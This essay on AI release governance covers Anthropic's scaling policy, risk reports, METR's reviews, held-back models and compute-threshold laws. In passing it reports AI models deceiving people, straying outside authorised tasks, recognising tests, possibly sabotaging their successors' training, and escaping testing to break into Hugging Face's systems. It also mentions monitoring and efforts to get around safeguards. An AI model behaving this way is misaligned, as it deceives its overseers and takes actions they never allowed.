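OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. From June 2020 it sold access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's answer. The company can log requests, block some of them, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

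A company that offers its model through an API can also charge for every request. When OpenAI announced its API, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would help pay for its research, including safety work; most people couldn't afford to run such a large model; and it could respond to misuse of the API, but nobody could recall published weights. In September 2020 it also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the model behind the API.

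Keeping weights and training methods private serves both safety and sales, so cases where safety costs money are better evidence of a lab's motives. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic turned away Chinese-controlled companies and held back its Mythos model for four months. Both decisions probably cost Anthropic revenue, although turning away those companies also fits Amodei's view that democracies should stay ahead in AI.

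A developer that withholds a model's weights could reduce the harm to science by letting trusted researchers examine them in a secure facility, though this would bring in no money. Without such access, outsiders can't study the model's internals, and they may be unable to repeat an experiment if the company changes the model behind the interface.

Closed access also depends on keeping the weights from leaking. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on its servers before the planned release of the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. A lab that relies on controlling access therefore has to treat computer security as part of its release decision.

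### How a threshold policy works

In a staged release, OpenAI decided at each step whether it had seen enough. A threshold policy commits a lab in advance to treat certain abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Its treatment of biological weapons involves four steps:

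1. Anthropic defines a dangerous capability. Here it is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
2. It tests its models for that capability.
3. If it can't rule the capability out, it adds safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights.
4. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

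The second step has been the hardest. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the post introducing version 3.0 that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use low scores as evidence of safety. High scores aren't good evidence of danger, because a model may know the theory and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out whether models can give that guidance. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end.

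In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having established that any model needed them. Separate programs called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and block material that could help with weapons. The company pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it exempts some vetted users who need the blocked material for legitimate work. These exemptions make access depend on who the user is, whereas under GPT-2's staged release everyone had to wait for the same date.

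Version 3.4 has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Help people with basic training make and use them | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those of May 2025 |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would need | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise governments |
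| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how it is monitored |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Improve security, log all critical development work and test alignment |

For the last threshold, Anthropic measures progress partly by effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Suppose that computing and efficiency each triple in a normal year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two, so doubling the pace means growing 81-fold in one year. Doubling what each researcher gets done wouldn't necessarily achieve this, since research also depends on things like the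 number of chips available for experiments.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

The first version was more specific about testing. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, or whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to leave a safety buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold until effective compute had grown sixfold. Since the next test would come by the time compute had grown fourfold, a margin of at least 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) would remain.

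This calculation works only if abilities grow predictably and the tests bring out everything a model can do. A year later Anthropic (2026) listed several ways it had fallen short. One round of tests was three days late. More seriously, the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and some left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, that can greatly improve its performance. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced the fixed buffer with rougher estimates and lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

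The most important promise in the first version was that Anthropic would stop developing and releasing its models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before they reached the next level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause | No promise to pause |
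| Safeguards for much stronger models | Required of Anthropic, but largely undefined | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Effect of what competitors do | Could loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency" | Decides whether the strictest promises apply |
| Regular reports on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |
| Published safety goals | No roadmap | A roadmap of non-binding goals |

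Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were too uncertain to convince them, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes the level of security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also repeated its argument that less careful developers would set the pace if it held back.

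Some of these reasons already applied in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. The promise to pause required nothing of the company then, because its models were far too weak to trigger it. By the time Anthropic withdrew the promise, its models were getting close to the thresholds and it might soon have had to pause. The company argues that withdrawing the promise openly, before reaching the higher levels, was more honest than defining the safeguards so loosely that they would be easy to meet.

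Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic expects to be in that situation, which is also where a pause would hurt the company most.

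### Reactions to the new policy

Williams and Freund give the policy a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research centre GovAI but expressing only their own views. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Its old promise to pause had made releasing such models more damaging to its reputation, and an actual pause would have been a convincing signal that the company thought the danger was real. A report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

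Williams and Freund became more positive when they considered what the promise had been worth. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and its policy included an exception that let it loosen its restrictions. In the first version, this applied only in extreme cases, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it applied if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the promise and then using this exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund therefore preferred an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes that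 no company can solve the problem alone.

How much the change matters depends largely on whether a promise is useful when the company might break it. Anthropic gave up something valuable if the embarrassment of breaking its promise would have delayed even one dangerous release, but the reports are an improvement if the company would have found a reason to continue anyway.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to such policies more fundamentally. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written before version 3.0, they argue that the public should decide how much risk to human life is acceptable, and that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. They contrast this with nuclear power and other fields, where society settled on limits that engineers then had to meet. In their view, AI developers have replaced established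 safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. Both versions of Anthropic's policy are open to this criticism. The current one asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't specify how unlikely, and Anthropic judges its own argument.

The roadmap is also largely self-assessed. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with outsiders' findings from April to September. Although the goal was specific enough to check, unlike the undefined safeguards in earlier versions, Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and declared it met.

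### Risk reports and their reviewers

A risk report covers a company's overall risk rather than a single model's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes unreleased models because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. For example, a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successors.

Its section on misalignment makes its argument in numbered claims that others can dispute one by one. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that the expected harm from known problems is low, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably stop a catastrophe if one of the earlier claims were wrong. The report also lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

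METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed that section in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to METR that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. METR's explanation for the low risk is worrying because the protection that comes from limited capabilities disappears as models improve.

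In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR saw a great deal of confidential evidence but could publish little of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore have a second opinion from outside Anthropic, but they can't check how METR reached it.

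Five days after METR's November reviews, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card that said Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic observes or expects.

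Before version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do the work of a junior researcher. Meeting the new threshold commits it to the work on security, logging and alignment, but not to a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that it had reached a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. The November announcement fits that argument, but it also shows that, in exchange for candour, Anthropic gave up much of what a declaration used to require of it.

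### Models held back in 2026

The clearest example of a lab refusing to release a finished model is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

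OpenAI shelved the model because of how it behaved, not because it had gained a dangerous capability. Capability thresholds don't cover this well, since a highly capable model that reliably stays within its instructions may be safe enough to release, while a weaker one that deceives its users may not be. The decision also shows that a test result can stop a planned launch, at least when a replacement is only weeks away.

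Digital Market Reports reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Outsiders can't easily judge a company's culture, although they can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't released. Robinson's criticism still deserves some weight, because outsiders depend on the reports he oversaw.

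Anthropic went further on November 30 and delayed a model it hadn't yet trained. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused general releases of new advanced models.

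The policy didn't require any of this, so Anthropic did voluntarily what it had stopped promising to do. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when nothing obliges it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a personal assurance, with no test or threshold attached.

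Anthropic has also begun to limit how quickly it uses new models for its own research. In a trial, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Amodei wants a longer general waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company is also moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work.

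Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% when the market opened that day. Investors evidently didn't regard a short delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking were circulating. Many safety campaigners weren't satisfied. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices to demand a ban on AI that builds better versions of itself.

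### Harms without a threshold

Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the breakdown of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its rules for users and its research on social effects. Bias test results, however bad, don't trigger anything under the policy, and neither do a model's energy use or the treatment of the people who label its data.

Staged release originally addressed a wider range of concerns. Besides commissioning the Oregon tests, OpenAI staff read at least 100 of GPT-2's responses to each of a set of prompts and recorded patterns, such as the model usually making a "criminal" a man. They found no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between GPT-2's two largest versions, and published a model card that cited Mitchell and colleagues' paper. The people who did this work later joined organizations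 on both sides of the divide. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell moved to Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, and Irene Solaiman joined Hugging Face, as Mitchell had.

A lab could write a threshold for bias using the same four steps. It might test whether a model recommends applicants less often when they write in African American English, and refuse to sell the model for hiring if the gap exceeds a set limit. People would disagree about the limit, and a single score can't represent every use of a general model. Anthropic acted on the biological threshold even though it is also hard to define and test, so the lack of a bias threshold reflects the company's priorities more than any technical obstacle.

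Release decisions come too late to address energy and labour, because by then the chips have used the electricity and the workers have labelled the data. A useful rule would have to apply before training, as Anthropic's six-week delay did. For instance, a lab could promise not to start a training run above a certain size until it had arranged new clean power for it and checked its contractors' wages. Automated research raises the same timing problem, because a model can speed up the development of its successors without ever being on sale. Anthropic has responded to that risk by including internal models in its risk reports and introducing the 14-day wait.

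Even some dangers that worry existential-safety researchers have no threshold. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy mentioned that it was assessing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but version 3.0 dropped this reference, along with those to radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic didn't explain why, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may consider these unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A few months later, models from several developers broke into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to block some cybersecurity tasks in its products, but none of its four thresholds specifies what level of hacking ability would make it hold a model back.

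### Who can overrule the lab

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is good enough and whether to go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

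The board and the Trust also have to approve a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Otherwise, the executives decide and then inform them. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's consent to the choice of reviewers. This partly fulfils researchers' 2021 proposal for a neutral board, though the Trust is part of Anthropic's own structure.

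At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the full risk report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that an expert would need to assess the risk. The reviewers have about 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreement, but they can't block a release.

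Under the policy, only Anthropic can hold back a model that its own executives want to release, and it can also change its own standards. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some changes gave outsiders more power, such as the Trust's right to demand a review, while others reduced what the company had to do. In May 2025, the month it turned on its stronger safeguards, Anthropic revised the security standard so that it no longer had to protect its weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be correct, but nobody outside the company had to agree before the change took effect.

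## Laws that use model scale to decide who is reviewed

Unlike a company's own safety policy, a law sets requirements that the company cannot rewrite. Lawmakers first have to decide which developers to cover, since most companies that train AI models pose no risk of catastrophe. The European Union, California and New York all chose a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties.

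### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, because it has already chosen the number of parameters and tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta could therefore have known months in advance that the model would be above the EU's threshold and below California's, but not whether it would be good at writing malware.

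Compute also correlated with ability, at least among models of the same period. Scaling laws linked more compute to lower loss, and the models that did best on tests were usually among the most expensive to train. A high threshold therefore covered a few rich companies and exempted universities and most start-ups. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had taken up the same threshold.

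The California Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. Under the law's criteria, developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the method should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. Compute does well on the first two, which explains much of its appeal, but worse on the third because outsiders have to guess it from a company's chips and spending. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

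### The thresholds in force

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | 0.3 times |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 32 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 318 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 318 times |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The lower figure comes from guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is only a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. The higher one is in the Act itself, which presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can then argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the same category based on factors such as its test results or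 number of users.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It counts the compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

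New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three states.

### Which critique each duty answers

Some of the duties respond to the concerns of ethics researchers and others to those of existential-safety researchers. The EU Act contains both kinds.

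| Duty | Concern it answers | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data | Ethics | All general-purpose models | No | No |
| Document energy use | Ethics | General-purpose models, except some open ones | No | No |
| Manage catastrophic or systemic risks | Safety | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ and $500 million in revenue | As in California |
| Report serious incidents | Safety | Above 10²⁵, without undue delay | Above 10²⁶, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Above 10²⁶, within 72 hours |

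This sorts the duties by the problem they address, which isn't always the reason they became law. Copyright holders, for example, were a major reason for the EU's data summary, in which developers must name their main datasets and list the websites that supplied the most text. The summary would have given Bender and her colleagues more information than most companies now publish, but much less than a datasheet, since it doesn't cover which groups of people appear in the data and how often. Developers give the energy figures to regulators on request, so the public still can't do for a new model the calculation that Patterson and colleagues did for GPT-3.

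The EU AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so discrimination could count. But the code of practice that most large developers follow requires them to always assess only four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

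California's definition is narrower. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, but the law sets no standard for its contents. They must also send the state an assessment of the risk from using their models internally, by default every three months, according to the National Law Review. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents.

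In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain this light approach as a response to uncertainty. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Existential-safety researchers had already persuaded several labs to write safety frameworks, so the law mostly turned a voluntary practice into a requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as a point of emerging consensus among lawmakers.

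A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets and has no compute threshold. SB 53 includes one idea that the ethics critics would recognise, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The plan resembles the shared centre that Strubell and colleagues proposed in 2019, but it depends on the state funding it.

### Harm from small models

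A compute threshold does not protect people from a small model that treats them unfairly. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model, of a kind that an ordinary office computer can run, to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

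Language models far below the threshold can also do this sort of damage. Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice in models including GPT-2. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 took 250 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, which would put California's threshold at about 80,000 times GPT-2's training compute. An employer could screen applicants with a model the size of GPT-2 without triggering a frontier law.

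The remedy for harm from small models is to regulate AI by its use. The EU Act also classes as high-risk, whatever their size, AI systems used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, although the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Such rules can coexist with a threshold for catastrophic risk. The threshold becomes a problem for people harmed by small models only if legislators enact it and assume AI needs no other rules.

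### Efficiency and the 10²⁶ line

Existential-safety researchers worry about small models for a different reason. If developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, dangerous ones will eventually fall below any fixed compute threshold. California's legislature anticipated this in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

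Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had made the general argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker's point was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than 20 times as many parameters. The smaller model had trained on far more text, 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion, so the difference in compute was less extreme:

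Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Even so, the better model used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker added that training compute doesn't measure improvements developers make after training, such as letting a model use tools or spend longer on each answer. She recommended changing the thresholds over time and combining them with other measures of risk.

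In 2024 this was mostly a prediction about frontier models, because the examples were models that nobody thought could cause a catastrophe. It is now a current problem. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many used "considerably less", according to the article as quoted by backslashN.

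SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. If they did, the company still has to publish a framework and report on internal risks. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so it wouldn't require one for the rest of the Claude range, however capable. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. A less careful rival that had trained only models below the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, even if its models were as good as Claude.

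The gap grows over time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year.

| Years later | Compute needed (operations) | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁶ | Borderline | Yes |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Barely |
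| 4 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

California's law would cover the first company to reach the ability but almost none of those that reached it more than a year later. The starting figures are close to Nesov's guesses for Claude. He guessed that Fable 5.0 may have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since may be worth a factor of three, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either number.

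The same problem affects proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Under Plan A, one such proposal discussed in the LessWrong thread, developers would openly share improvements in training methods, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could be enough to train them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which may still be more than 10²⁶ operations.

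California could lower its threshold, but that would cover more developers. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, although it stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, saying it would burden smaller companies and favour rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks said that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the cutoff. But according to figures Kaplan disclosed four days later, most of one leading lab's models took no more than ten times the cutoff.

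The cost of training gives a rough idea of who would be affected. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, and at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million, excluding staff and experiments. A well-funded start-up could afford that, so Sacks is right that the rule would extend beyond the largest companies. Such a start-up could probably also afford to write a safety framework, but months of specialist testing would be a heavier burden.

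### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as an initial filter. Compute should be used to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and precautions should then depend on evidence about the models themselves. On this view, Hooker's examples show that compute is a poor measure of danger, but a filter can still be useful if it flags many harmless models. Developers of those models have to run some tests and file some documents, whereas if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody outside the company may examine it at all. The threshold should therefore be low and trigger only light duties.

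The EU's arrangement is closer to this than California's is, since its compute threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can add models below it or exempt models above it. California's law offers more certainty. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises its compute and revenue thresholds for giving the law a clear, narrow scope, though it too says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

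*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared by experts at the governor's request, helped shape SB 53. It cautions against relying on a single number. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report's objection is that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad. A small model that helps people design malware should attract scrutiny, while a larger one that only analyses business data might not need it. The firm describes a system of tiers based on a model's abilities, who has access to it, where people use it and how it responds to attempts to make it misbehave.

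Tested capability is clearly a better measure of danger than compute, but it is hard to use as the trigger for review. Regulators can't know what a model can do until someone tests it, and the law has to specify who must run the tests. Anthropic's experience testing models for biological weapons risk also suggests that quick tests soon stop being informative and thorough ones take too long. Capability tests make more sense as a second stage, after the law has used compute or an equally simple measure to decide who must run them.

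A revenue threshold is easy to check from a company's accounts and spares small firms, but revenue has little to do with danger. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, so adding the revenue test can only shrink the group that has those duties. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would have only the lighter duties.

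Pachocki has proposed another trigger, in which labs would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. They wouldn't cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Unlike compute, loss reflects better training methods, because a more efficient method lowers it without extra operations. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures. However, loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, and regulators would need every company to measure loss on the same text.

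### Proposals in California and Congress

In 2026 the debate moved from whom the laws should cover to what regulators could do. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the request came after OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify under that provision.

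In November California went further and recommended new legislation (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting each write its own. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down, and it could limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

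*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create similar federal powers. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
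| What developers must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system | Safety standards set by the government |
| How the government could stop a release | A power to block dangerous models | By refusing approval | An order from the Commerce Secretary |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait for permission to release a model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as making the Trump administration's current approach official. Under the FRONTIER Act, a release could go ahead unless the government stepped in. The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before a company used a model internally, so it would cover systems that help to build their successors. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

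None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that would have. That draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast companies' models grow more capable, or limit the "inputs" to building them. Training compute is one of those inputs, so the government could restrict scale itself, which no compute threshold does. The draft is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

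Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach when the law passes would take about 2 × 10²⁵ by the time those measures start.

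## How separate the two communities are, and whether one distracts from the other

Many ethics researchers say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. If they are right, this might help explain why California's frontier law deals only with catastrophic risks. But the two communities might work separately, as most research specialties do, without either distracting from the other. Two studies have measured how separate they are.

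### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, FAccT and AIES, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that one list. Only 9.5% of papers had keywords from both lists. They labelled each author in the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers.

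They found that 83.1% of co-author links joined two people from the same camp. The share was lower for each camp separately, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a link between the camps counts against both of those figures but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the camps, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

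The two groups mostly work apart. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, only about half of the links would have connected people in the same camp, and the actual share is higher.

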